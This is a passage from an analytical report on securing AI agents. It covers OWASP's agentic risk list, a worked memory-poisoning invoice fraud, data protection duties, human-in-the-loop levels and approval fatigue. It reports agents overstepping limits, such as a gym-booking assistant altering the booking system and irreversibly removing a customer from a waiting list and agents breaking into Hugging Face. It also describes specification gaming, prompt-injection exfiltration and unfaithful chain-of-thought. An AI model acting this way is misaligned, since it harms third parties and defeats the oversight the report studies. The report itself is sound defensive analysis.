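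The agencies' later statements mostly follow the milder version. In its release notice, CISA warned against broad access to sensitive data and critical systems but did not repeat the restriction to low-risk tasks. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". Because the lead agency gave this advice after a serious incident, it is probably the best indication of what the agencies expect from organisations.

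Outside readers interpret the guidance differently. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* summarises it as a recommendation to use agents only where strictly necessary, which is stricter than most of the guidance. Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* focuses on the agencies' remarks about immature testing, which it calls a "candid admission that general guidance has inherent limits". Forrester, a research firm, presents its own framework as the way to address those limits, so it has an interest in pointing them out. The point is still fair, because the agencies set no threshold for low risk. They recommend classifying each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility, but organisations have to decide for themselves what counts as low risk.

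A stronger objection is that the risk of a task is a poor guide to the risk of the agent that performs it. In the procurement scenario, converting a currency was a low-risk task, but the agent that used the result had enough access to cause the damage. The advice works better as a limit on permissions. A company could let an agent that can only draft documents help with sensitive purchases, and refuse to let an agent schedule meetings if that requires access to every employee's mailbox.

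In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period and irreversibly removed another customer from a waiting list, although few people would consider booking a class a high-risk task. The agency repeated its advice that individuals should keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but also told them to avoid giving agents broad access and to review what agents do, especially where other people may be affected. It added that operators of online services should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses in their software. The customer removed from the waiting list had not chosen to use an agent and depended on the gym's software to block the change.

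## Memory: OWASP's risk list and data protection law

A check on a tool call covers the request but doesn't show much about where its details came from. The account number in a payment request, for example, may come from a note that the agent stored a month earlier. One entry in the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, the industry list that the six agencies recommend for threat modelling, covers such notes. According to Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, more than 100 security experts, researchers and practitioners worked on the list, which OWASP published on 9 December 2025. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a page in an open-source governance framework, describes the entries as the ten most critical security risks for these systems.

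| Code | Entry | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Someone redirects the agent to a different goal, for example by prompt injection |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | Someone exploits the agent's credentials or excessive access |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An outside tool or component is faulty or malicious |
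| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs code that nobody meant it to run |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | False or malicious information enters what the agent remembers or retrieves |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept forged or altered messages from each other |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents and systems |
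| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Someone takes advantage of a person's trust in the agent |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its intended purpose and carries on acting |

The list mixes parts of an agent, attackers' actions and ways for harm to spread, so here too one event can have several labels. The fraudulent invoice would come under ASI01 when the hidden line redirects the agent, ASI06 when the agent stores the false account number, and ASI02 when it pays. The list works better as a checklist than as a taxonomy, which would need a rule for choosing between those three labels, although AI Era's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (ASI Top 10)* calls it "the definitive agentic risk taxonomy". Security companies already use the list to present their products. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here*, for example, advertises monitoring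 against ASI02 and ASI03.

### Kinds of memory

When an agent "remembers" a supplier, ordinary software usually saves a piece of text and later adds it to the model's input, without changing the model itself. A company can therefore control the agent's memory by controlling what the software saves, where it saves it and when it retrieves it.

The current context is everything in the model's input for a task, including the company's instructions, the clerk's message, the invoice and the results of tool calls. It normally disappears when the session ends, but stored notes remain. An agent might note that a supplier sends two copies of every invoice, and read the note the following month. Notes that several users or agents can read and write form a shared store, so an agent that handles deliveries can use something the invoice agent found out.

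A retrieval index covers documents that the agent did not write, such as contracts, manuals and old emails. Software converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When the agent needs information, the software finds the passages closest in meaning to the agent's query and adds them to the model's input. An attacker without access to the agent's notes may still be able to influence it by getting a document into a folder that the index covers.

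*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), also counts activity logs as a "shadow memory". Poisoning is less of a concern for these logs because agents seldom read them, but they often hold more personal data than agents' notes do.

Descriptions of ASI06 differ on how much it covers. Vectorize's *OWASP ASI06* defines it by persistence, in contrast to a prompt injection that ends with the session. Zealynx's *OWASP ASI06 Explained* lists three routes for an attack: the retrieval index, long-term memory, and filling the context with so much of the attacker's text that legitimate material is displaced. A very long email might push the company's own instructions out of the model's input. That attack could end with the session, so it fits the word "context" in the entry's name better than "memory".

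### From a hidden line to a payment

OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), by a co-lead of the memory entry, explains that the problem arises when an agent "does not just process untrusted input, but carries it forward". The invoice company could lose money this way even if its staff stopped the original fraud.

Suppose that on 3 March a fraudster sends an invoice in the name of a regular supplier, with a new account number in hidden text. The clerk notices that the company ordered nothing that week, rejects the invoice and forgets about it. But the agent read the invoice before she rejected it, and saved a one-line note that says "New bank account for this supplier", followed by the number. The note doesn't mention the invoice, the hidden text or the rejection.

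On 17 March, the software that tidies the agent's notes merges this note into a profile of the supplier, next to its correct address and contact names. It then copies the profile to a store that all forty clerks' agents share.

On 2 April, a different clerk forwards a genuine invoice. It has no hidden text, so a filter on incoming documents finds nothing. The agent takes the account number from the profile and sends the payment request with a valid token that names the second clerk.

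The supplier complains in May. An investigator who starts from the April payment finds a genuine invoice, an authorised clerk and a correctly identified agent. To find the cause, she has to trace the payment back to the profile, the profile to the note, and the note to an invoice the company never paid.

An ordinary prompt injection would have ended on 3 March, when the clerk rejected the invoice. This false record remained after the session, no longer showed its source, and reached a person who had never seen the fraudster's email. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06* adds that many small false entries can gradually shift what an agent has stored without any single one looking suspicious, and that agents working together can pass contaminated memory to each other.

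The delay also gave the company thirty days between the write and the payment in which a check could have found the false record. When an injection triggers a payment at once, software can stop it only in the moment before the request goes to the bank.

### Controls from the write to the clean-up

The most reliable control is still not to store what the agent doesn't need, such as bank details. The AEPD recommends that companies consider switching off persistent memory, if necessary only for high-risk subtasks, so that malicious instructions cannot persist. Its guidance distinguishes this from prompting the agent to ignore stored text, which stays in memory and which the model may still use.

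AEPD also separates the organisation's memory, which its IT staff manage, from each user's memory. AEPD would keep the user's memory from affecting certain actions, such as the use of particular tools or a final decision. The invoice agent could then remember that a clerk likes short summaries, but it could not take an account number from the same notes. But the agent would also forget some useful corrections, so a clerk who has explained a supplier's odd numbering system may have to explain it again.

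Any note the company allows should carry a record of its source. AEPD wants companies to be able to trace where data came from, when they obtained it, who changed or used it, and for what purpose. PointGuard AI recommends "provenance scoring", which gives more weight to entries from reliable sources. Software has to attach the record, because the hidden text might mislead the model into naming the supplier register as the source. If the software merges several notes into one profile, it should keep the source of each fact or give the whole profile the rating of the least reliable note. Otherwise, a line from a rejected invoice will be trusted as much as the supplier's confirmed address.

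Validation means checking an entry before the software stores it. Here, a comparison with the supplier register would have shown that the account numbers differed. A filter that looks for injected commands could easily have missed the problem, because the note contained no command. Validation is also weak when the company has nothing to compare an entry with. For example, if an email claims that a supplier now prefers a different contact, there may be no register to check this against.

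Checks can also happen when the agent reads an entry. PointGuard AI suggests human review when the agent recalls something for a high-risk purpose, and AEPD gives the example of asking for authorisation before an agent uses credentials from its memory in a critical subtask. This catches entries that were harmless for one task but are dangerous for another, though it gives people more approvals to handle.

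Keeping a separate memory for each user limits how far a false entry can spread. AEPD describes two extremes. In one, a single repository holds everything and the agent picks what to use. In the other, the organisation divides memory by activity, by case within each activity and by user within each case. With separate memories, the false account number would have reached one clerk's agent instead of forty. That clerk could still have paid the fraudster on the supplier's next invoice, because separation doesn't correct the entry. Separation matters even more when several companies rent the same agent service, because a fault in a common index could bring one company's documents into another's answers. PointGuard AI lists such a leak among its examples of ASI06.

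Unconfirmed entries should also expire. With a ten-day limit, the false note would have disappeared on 13 March, before the software merged it into the profile. AEPD suggests removing unused or outdated entries, but an agent may read a false account number every week if the supplier invoices often. The limit should therefore run from the last time somebody confirmed the entry, not the last time the agent read it. Expiry is a weaker defence against a fraudster who sends the same invoice every few days.

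The last control is rollback, which restores an earlier state of the memory. AEPD recommends version control with rollback for updates to an agent's components, and a company could use the same method for memory. Going back to 2 March would remove the false note, but also two months of genuine notes from forty clerks. If the company has properly recorded where its notes came from, it can instead delete only the false note and everything derived from it, though neither method recovers the money.

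### Attempts and successes

Some businesses already try to plant text in other people's assistants as a form of marketing. The text stays in the assistant's memory and biases its later recommendations to the user. Roval AI's *Agent memory poisoning* reports that in February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers described 50 distinct attempts over 60 days, involving 31 companies. Microsoft said the barrier to such an attack was "as low as installing a plugin".

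These figures show that memory poisoning happens outside laboratories and that otherwise legitimate companies can be responsible. The figures count attempts, so they cannot be used to estimate how often an assistant stores the text or changes its recommendation.

To measure that, a tester has to check whether the agent stores the false text from each attack, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it. Suppose a tester sends 100 malicious invoices. The agent stores an account number from 50 of them, retrieves 20 of these numbers the following month and sends payments to 12 of them. The success rate is 50% if the tester counts stored numbers, but 12% if the tester counts payments.

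The stages also show what each defence achieves. Validation would reduce the 50, separation between users might reduce the 20, and a fixed rule about payees could reduce the 12 to zero. With only the payee rule, though, 50 false notes would remain in memory and might mislead the agent about something else. The tester should also measure the agent's performance on ordinary work, since an agent that stores nothing would get a perfect security score but might be of little use to the clerks.

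Tests of prompt injection often miss the later stages of an attack because they score what an agent does during a single task. An agent that ignores a hidden instruction to make a payment could pass such a test and still store the account number in memory.

In June 2026, OWASP released Agent Memory Guard, open-source software that screens an agent's memory while the agent runs, according to Kiteworks' *AI Agents Are Being Hijacked Through Their Own Memory*. Because the code is public, researchers can attack it and publish the results without OWASP's permission. This is useful because much of the advice on securing memory, including the lists of controls from PointGuard AI and other security companies, comes from firms that sell memory protection.

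### Personal data in memory

Companies also have a legal reason to control an agent's memory. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it apply when an organisation handles personal data, which means information about identifiable people. This includes customers' addresses and the bank details of a supplier who trades under her own name.

In January 2026, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on agentic AI that includes "learning and memory" among four capabilities agents are likely to have. The report presents early thinking, and the ICO states that it is neither guidance nor a formal regulatory expectation. The duties it discusses are still binding, and organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal data. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data,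 had discussed similar issues two months earlier in its foresight report, *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025).

Suppose a customer of the furniture shop asks for help with a delivery because she is recovering from a hip operation, and the agent saves this in its notes.

The principle of purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. The shop can use the note to send two people with the sofa. If its marketing agent finds the note in a shared memory store and emails the customer an offer on a reclining chair, it is probably using the data for a different purpose. The note also contains data about her health, which the law protects more strictly as special category data.

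The ICO warns that companies may define purposes too broadly to accommodate general-purpose agents. A purpose such as "helping customers" would cover the delivery, the marketing email and almost anything else. According to NAVEX's *Key data protection considerations for agentic AI in the UK*, the ICO favours a specified purpose for each stage of development and use. The EDPS doubts that this will always be possible, because an agent that gathers data across several systems may find new uses for it while pursuing its goal. Dividing the memory by activity would help, as it does against poisoning, because the marketing agent could not read the delivery notes.

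A purpose can also change without any decision by the shop. *Double Agents* (Browne, Capel and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a confederation of European data protection organisations, describes a company that sets up an agent for a narrow task. After a platform update or a new partner's integration, the agent starts processing data from other agents, although nobody has carried out a data protection impact assessment, the formal review that the law requires for high-risk processing. An assessment of the shop's delivery agent could also become outdated if the agent's supplier switched on a shared memory.

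Storage limitation requires an organisation to delete or anonymise personal data once it no longer needs it. The shop has little reason to keep the note about the operation after the sofa arrives, though it may need the address until the guarantee expires. The AEPD therefore recommends separate deadlines for different categories of data. The ICO opposes processing information "just because" it may be useful someday, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*. Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* makes a similar point about data that companies keep to "optimize performance".

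This advice conflicts with one of the main attractions of memory. An agent that recalls a customer's earlier problems can save her from explaining them again, and nobody knows in advance which details will help. The EDPS also notes that persistent memory lets agents keep context, improve and correct mistakes. The shop could ask the customer whether she wants it to remember her needs for future deliveries. If she agreed, the shop would have a specific purpose and a better reason for keeping the note.

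Data protection law comes closest to OWASP's concerns in its duty of accuracy. Organisations must keep personal data accurate and correct errors promptly. If the customer was writing about her mother's operation and the agent recorded it as her own, each later use repeats the mistake. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, reports the ICO's concern that wrong information in an agent's memory can harm accuracy at scale. Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026) describes the concern that errors spread across databases and other agents. The ICO also counts false information that an attacker plants in memory as a new security risk, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*. A poisoned record about a person can therefore breach the duty of accuracy and suggest that the company's security was inadequate.

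People can in many cases ask an organisation to erase their data, but the shop has to find the data first. The note about the operation may not contain the customer's name, and copies may exist in her profile, the shared store, the retrieval index and another agent's summary. If staff delete the note but forget the index, the agent may retrieve the same sentence the next day. Data Protection Report describes the ICO's concern that one person's information can be hard to find or amend in such systems.

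The EDPS goes further and expects rights such as access and erasure to be "very difficult to achieve" in agentic systems. According to the AEPD, an organisation whose agent stores personal data in memory must design the system from the start so that people can see, correct and erase their data, restrict its use and object to it. In practice, this requires a catalogue of what the memory contains, a search function and links between each note and its copies. Those links would also have let the invoice company remove the false account number from the supplier's profile.

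### Deleted notes and complete logs

Suppose the customer asks the shop to delete her data in June. Staff clear her notes, her profile and the index. The audit log still contains her original email, because it records the model's full input at every step.

Security advice generally favours keeping logs unaltered. The rule that agents may not alter logs doesn't prevent authorised staff from deleting an entry, but a log is weaker evidence if somebody can remove parts of it on request.

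Data protection officers want detailed logs too. Browne and colleagues propose a separate compliance agent that checks each of the main agent's actions beforehand and allows, flags, blocks or escalates it. Its log would give overseers and the data protection officer a continuous record of those actions. Browne and colleagues do not discuss how long to keep this record, which could become one of the company's largest collections of personal data.

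According to the AEPD, logs allow audits, help establish responsibility and deter abuse, but they can also amount to "hyper-surveillance" of the people who use the agent. A company may also be tempted to reuse the logs to adjust its models. If one language model serves several activities, its log can combine details about the same person that the company had kept separate.

The right to erasure does not cover data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim, so the shop can usually keep the customer's invoice for as long as tax law requires. Keeping her remark about the operation in an old technical log would be much harder to justify.

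One solution is to put less in the log. AEPD suggests that a component shared by several activities, such as the language model, record only the source and type of each request. Each activity can then keep its own record of the content, with its own deadline. The shop's permanent log could show that the agent created note 4817 from a certain email on 4 May and that staff deleted the note on 12 June, without including the note's text.

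But note 4817 might have been part of an attack. If the invoice company had deleted the content of its logs after 30 days, the investigator in May could have seen that the agent stored something on 3 March, but not the false account number or the hidden text. A company should therefore consider how long it usually takes to discover a fraud when it sets the deadline for deleting log content. For supplier payments that could be several months, while for a note about a sofa delivery a few weeks may be enough.

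AEPD also recommends keeping the inputs behind a decision so that staff can rerun it. After data is deleted, a rerun may not give a faithful result, and the company has to accept that it cannot reproduce some old decisions.

Rollback can undo deletions. If the shop restores its memory to the state of 1 June, the customer's deleted notes come back. The shop therefore needs a list of deletions to repeat after every restoration, and that list has to identify her notes. Internal reference numbers would identify them with less personal data than her name and address.

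### Why identity gets more attention

Security bodies have written much more about identity than about memory, while the Spanish data protection authority's guidance has the opposite emphasis.

| Text | Identity | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA framework | Detailed rules on unique, traceable identities | No row in the table of sample controls |
| NIST concept paper | The subject of the whole project | No area of its own, though data flows cover the origin of inputs |
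| OWASP list | One entry, ASI03 | One entry, ASI06 |
| AEPD | One of thirteen headings on the design of agents | One of four groups of vulnerabilities, and a separate part with seven measures |

The most obvious reason is that the bodies have different purposes. Data protection authorities enforce rules about stored information, so an agent's memory falls directly within their work. NIST's project began as work on access to company systems.

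Agencies can also recommend specific methods for managing identity, because AI agents can use standards that companies already know. Memory has no equally established standards. One supplier may save an agent's notes as plain text files and another may keep them in a database that the customer never sees, so it is hard to write advice more specific than "record the source".

Outsiders can also check an agent's identity more easily than its memory. A bank can verify an agent's token before it accepts a payment, but it normally cannot inspect the notes the agent took the account number from. Only the company that runs the agent, or its supplier, can do that.

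Data protection law covers information about people, and AEPD excludes agents in organisations where no personal data is processed. A limited company's account number is not normally personal data, so the false supplier record that cost the invoice company its money could fall outside data protection law, the area with the most detailed official advice on memory. For that record, the company would depend mainly on general security duties and OWASP's voluntary list.

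## Planning and human approval: the UK cyber security centre's interim guidance

An agent with accurate notes and narrow permissions can still make a bad plan. If the clerk at the invoice company asks her agent to "clear the overdue invoices", meaning pay them, it may cancel them instead, even though nobody has attacked it and every record it reads is correct. On 20 August 2026 the NCSC published interim advice on agents that behave in ways nobody intended. Mascellino reports that the advice followed several such incidents, and that the NCSC is still working on the formal guidance that will replace it.

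The NCSC's advice is mainly for organisations that want highly autonomous agents. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the central recommendation is to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before choosing any controls. Some agents only make suggestions, while others change live systems with little or no human involvement and can do far more damage if they malfunction.

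### In, on or out of the loop

The NCSC distinguishes three levels of human involvement. A human in the loop approves actions before they happen. A human on the loop monitors the agent and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the agent works without human review.

Suppose the manager who supervises the invoice agent goes to lunch. If she is in the loop, payments wait until she returns, whereas if she is on the loop, they go ahead unless she stops them, so the agent runs without human oversight while she is away. For higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends both human oversight and software-enforced limits, and wants named people to be responsible for what the agent does.

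The labels are easy to confuse. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, lists agents that only suggest, agents that act with approval at each step and agents that act alone. The article then gives the NCSC's three terms in the same order, which would put approval at each step "on" the loop, whereas Turner's account puts it "in" the loop. A company should therefore record what the person does as well as the label.

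Singapore's IMDA has four levels, which it adapted from work at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute.

| IMDA's level | What the person does | Closest NCSC level |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | In the loop |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, and can pause the agent or take over at any time | In the loop for those steps, on the loop between them |
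| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, or steps in after failures | In the loop at a few points |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may audit the actions later | On the loop if the person can intervene, otherwise out of it |

IMDA's scale is more useful for mixed arrangements, which are common in companies. The NCSC's scale is clearer about agents that need no approval, because it distinguishes a supervisor who can stop a payment from an auditor who reviews it afterwards.

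Some companies use such levels to decide how closely to examine an agent before allowing it. The pharmaceutical company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, has five levels of agency. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and those at the higher levels go to MSD's system architects. MSD is also installing software that enforces its policies while agents run, and will not enable the higher levels until that software is in place.

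### Limits outside the model

The NCSC warns organisations not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model, which "can be bypassed" (quoted by Heaton). These safeguards are also general, because suppliers design them for many customers. A model may refuse to write malware but still make a payment of £4,800 to an unfamiliar account, because such a payment is ordinary for most companies. Where an organisation could not accept the consequences of a failure, the NCSC suggests further safeguards, including classifiers, which can flag suspicious text or actions, and deterministic provers, which can check mathematically whether something satisfies a fixed rule.

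The NCSC agrees with IMDA that instructions to the model are not enough alone. They should state what the agent is expected to achieve, what it may do and when it must stop and ask. But Turner reports that important constraints can disappear during long tasks, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text and the software around it may compress earlier material. An instruction to ask a manager about payments above £5,000 might be gone by the fortieth invoice. The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions.

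The NCSC also wants every agent to run in a sandbox, an environment that controls which files, programs and networks it can reach. It describes four levels of network restriction. At the lowest level, the agent can reach the whole internet. At the second, it can contact only approved destinations, and at the third, only the service that runs the model. At the highest, it has no outside connection, and the model runs inside the sandbox.

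These restrictions matter even for an agent that can read data but not change it. Heaton explains that a malicious web page can contain instructions for an agent to add private data to the next web address it visits. The attacker then finds the data in the request. A list of approved destinations prevents this unless the attacker controls one of them.

The NCSC recommends several layers of isolation because agents may find weaknesses in a sandbox. It also wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately, which may require cutting off the agent's network access and its connection to the model as well as stopping the program.

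### Four ways for a plan to fail

IMDA attributes bad plans to inventing facts or misreading what the user meant. The overdue invoices are an example of misread intent. The agent's plan may be orderly and each step may succeed, but the result is the opposite of what the clerk wanted.

Other plans cannot work. For example, the agent might plan to match every bill to a purchase order, although the company never raises purchase orders for electricity. It won't find an order for the electricity bill, and might then do something harmful, such as choosing an unrelated order for a similar amount.

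Drift occurs when an agent starts with a suitable plan and gradually departs from it. For example, it might check the first twenty invoices for duplicates and then stop checking, perhaps because the software dropped the instruction when compressing the agent's input. A supervisor who watched only the beginning would see nothing wrong.

Finally, an agent can take a shortcut that satisfies the wording of its goal but not the purpose, which ASD's ACSC and its partners call specification gaming. For example, an agent told to leave no unmatched invoices in the queue by five o'clock could move them all to an "On hold" folder, which would empty the queue but leave the suppliers unpaid. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, the NCSC warns that agents can pursue goals in undesirable ways if people do not clearly define the goals and the acceptable methods.

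### How small errors add up

Even a good plan becomes less likely to succeed as it gets longer. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99% reliability per step, ten steps all succeed about 90% of the time, 50 steps about 60% of the time, and 100 steps about 37% of the time. To complete nine out of ten 50-step tasks without an error, an agent would need to be about 99.8% reliable at each step.

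Real steps are seldom independent. At 99% reliability per step, 100 runs of 50 steps each would contain 50 errors. If the steps were independent, about 60 runs would be free of errors, but the number could range from 50, if every error fell in a different run, to 99, if all the errors fell in the same run.

Agents' errors probably cluster to some extent, because misreading an instruction at the start can spoil everything that follows. If they do, more than 60 runs may be free of errors, but the runs with errors will be worse. The invented inventory figure in IMDA's example is a failure of this kind.

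Multiplying the success rates is also valid when the steps are not independent, as long as 99% is each step's success rate when all the previous steps have gone right. Tests on short tasks may not measure that rate. An agent that is 99% reliable at step three may be less reliable at step forty, when it is working from a summary.

Not every error ruins the task, either. An agent that opens the wrong purchase order may notice that the amounts differ and look again. If checks catch nine out of ten errors early enough for the agent to correct them, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and about 95% of 50-step runs succeed. A check in the middle of a task can therefore raise the success rate more than a slightly better model would.

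### Controls on a plan, from firmest to weakest

A fixed workflow is the strictest control because ordinary software decides the order of the steps and the model only does the work within them. Bank of Singapore uses one to draft memos on the sources of its clients' wealth. According to a case study by its parent company, OCBC, each agent has a narrow task, such as extracting figures or drafting text, and can start only when the workflow calls it. Staff review the work after the agents have assessed the financial documents, and again at the end. The agents cannot change the order of the steps, but one could still copy the wrong income figure, so the early review is useful.

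Bounded goals let the agent choose its own steps within stated limits. The clerk could give it twelve named invoices, tell it to leave any it cannot match in the queue, and allow it one hour. This removes the incentive for the "On hold" shortcut. Software can enforce the list and the time limit, but whether unmatched invoices stay in the queue depends on the model following the instruction.

In a plan review, a person reads the agent's plan before the agent starts. IMDA notes that editing the plan may be more productive than simply approving or rejecting it. Plan review is probably the best defence against misread intent, because the clerk would see the word "cancel" and correct it. Review doesn't help much if the plan is vague ("resolve outstanding items") or if the agent later departs from it.

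A company can also require approval only for chosen steps. IMDA suggests checkpoints for irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can read files without asking but needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. If a command looks suspicious, the agent has to ask again even if the user has approved similar commands before. But a person who approves steps one at a time can miss a bad plan, because each step may look reasonable on its own.

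Monitoring is weaker still, because the agent has often acted before anyone notices. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to examine transcripts, access logs and network traffic in near real time and afterwards. It suggests they might run early experiments during office hours, when more people are available to intervene, and let the agent work at night and on weekends once the controls have proved effective. IMDA also recommends automatic alerts for events such as repeated failed attempts to use a tool.

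The weakest control is to ask the model whether its own plan follows the user's instructions. This takes little effort and may catch a careless mistake, but a model that took "clear" to mean "cancel" is likely to repeat the mistake when it reviews the plan. Cyber Sierra's arrangement is stronger because it adds numerical checks.

This ranking reflects how easily an agent can get around each control, but a company cannot always use the strongest one. For example, nobody could write a fixed workflow for finding out why supplier costs rose last year, so the company would have to set bounded goals, review the agent's plan and limit what the agent can change.

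### Sixty, thirty and ten per cent

The automation company Dayos applies different controls to each tier of IT requests. It scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The figures and descriptions in the table come from the company's own account to IMDA.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
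|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Resolves the ticket after the user confirms its proposal; no engineer takes part |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems, corrections to data mappings | Diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Releases of live software, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

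This is sensible, because an engineer who approved every password reset would have less time for the 30% of tickets that require a diagnosis. Dayos also audits a sample of the first tier biweekly and says it can correct errors there without lasting damage, because every action is reversible.

That claim is too strong for password resets. If an attacker poses as an employee and gets her password reset, staff can restore her account, but the attacker may already have read her emails. Asking the user to confirm doesn't help either, because the attacker is the one confirming. The boundary between the tiers is also unclear. Access requests are in the first tier and changes to permissions are in the third, but granting an access request normally changes somebody's permissions. Dayos may use narrower definitions in practice, and another company would need to write them down before copying the scheme.

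The NCSC has begun similar work on security tasks. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes a framework, published in September, for estimating the risk of defensive actions and finding the safest ones to automate. The safest are often those in which the agent advises a person and changes nothing itself. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks more research is needed on how to prove that "low risk" actions really are low risk.

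### Do people read what they approve?

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has worked well. An approver who has seen 200 correct payments will probably check the next one less carefully. The problem also matters legally, because the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

Most available figures on human approval of agents' actions come from programmers who use Claude Code. They approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic acknowledges that most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. The high rate could reflect habit, but it does not measure how many dangerous commands people approve.

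Anthropic ran a more informative test. Hyrax, a software vendor, reports on its blog that testers faced 1,053 dangerous commands and stopped 143, or 13.6%. They stopped roughly 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did not get worse as sessions went on.

These results are evidence against the idea that a person with an "Approve" button is a strong safeguard. But Anthropic published them to support a product change, and its product now uses the classifier by default on several plans, so independent replication would be valuable. The classifier also let 116 dangerous commands through, and a fair comparison must count the safe commands it blocks.

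Hyrax adds that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with about 3% of individual requests. It infers that developers read plans carefully and click through individual requests. That is plausible, but users also have more reasons to reject a plan. They may prefer another approach, whereas they have little to object to in a request to list the files in a folder. The figures still support asking users for fewer, larger decisions, because a plan gives them enough context to disagree.

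Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* summarises an earlier Anthropic study, in which users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without individual approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. This doesn't prove that individual users became more trusting, since people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session.

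Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. In the NCSC's terms, they seem to have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop. That may be a good use of a programmer's attention if she can undo the agent's edits, but it would be a poor way to supervise payments, because the money may have gone before anyone interrupts. In the longest sessions, top users let the agent work for more than 40 minutes, enough time for 2,400 tool calls at one call a second.

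IMDA proposes that companies audit their approvers. Companies could measure how often people reject or change what the agent proposes (the override rate) and how long they take to respond. A low override rate or very quick responses may mean that approval has become a formality. IMDA also suggests looking for approvers whose decisions differ greatly from everybody else's.

Both measures are useful warnings, but they are hard to interpret alone. A manager who rejects 30 of 1,000 payments may have caught every bad one, or she may have rejected 30 good payments and approved 30 bad ones. Her override rate is the same in either case. Response times are also ambiguous, because four seconds may be plenty for a regular £40 bill. A company could learn more by occasionally inserting harmless test requests that an attentive person should reject, and counting how many the manager catches.

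The form of an approval request also affects the decision. IMDA recommends that requests be short and make the risk clear, and that approvers give written reasons for high-risk actions. The approver also needs relevant expertise. Someone who asks an agent to write software because she cannot program is poorly qualified to judge whether the code is secure.

### The agent's own reasons

Many agents produce a chain of thought, a step-by-step text that appears to explain how the model reached its answer. IMDA warns that this text, which approvers find helpful, is not analogous to human reasoning and may not faithfully explain what the agent did. It cites Anthropic's paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, whose title is its main finding.

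This weakens IMDA's sample control of logging the agent's plan and reasoning for the user to check. The plan is worth checking because the user can compare it with her request, and software can compare it with the agent's later actions. The reasoning is weaker evidence. Dayos's audits have a similar limitation if the reviewer mainly reads the agent's account of why it categorised a ticket as it did. She would learn more by reading the original ticket, classifying it herself and comparing her category with the agent's.

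An agent's stated reasons can still give developers something to test. In the Singapore trial of computer-use agents, the logs contained the agent's reasons for entering unnecessary personal details. The developers could test those reasons by telling the agent which fields were optional and repeating the task.

The risk is greatest when the approver has only the explanation to go on. X0PA, a recruitment software company, shows recruiters a score for each candidate and a rationale for the ranking, then lets them choose the shortlist. It also trains them to expect mistakes about unusual careers. A fluent rationale might mention a candidate's qualifications when a two-year career break had lowered her score. A recruiter could check this by submitting the same application without the break and seeing whether the score changes.

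## The EU AI Act, a binding law with no category for agents

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by what they are for, so it can treat two systems differently even if they contain the same language model and similar tools. Software that scores job applicants, as X0PA's does, is high-risk, and companies that sell or use it in the EU will have to meet strict requirements. An agent that pays invoices normally falls outside the high-risk class, even though it can send thousands of pounds to a fraudster.

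### Purpose for systems, capability for models

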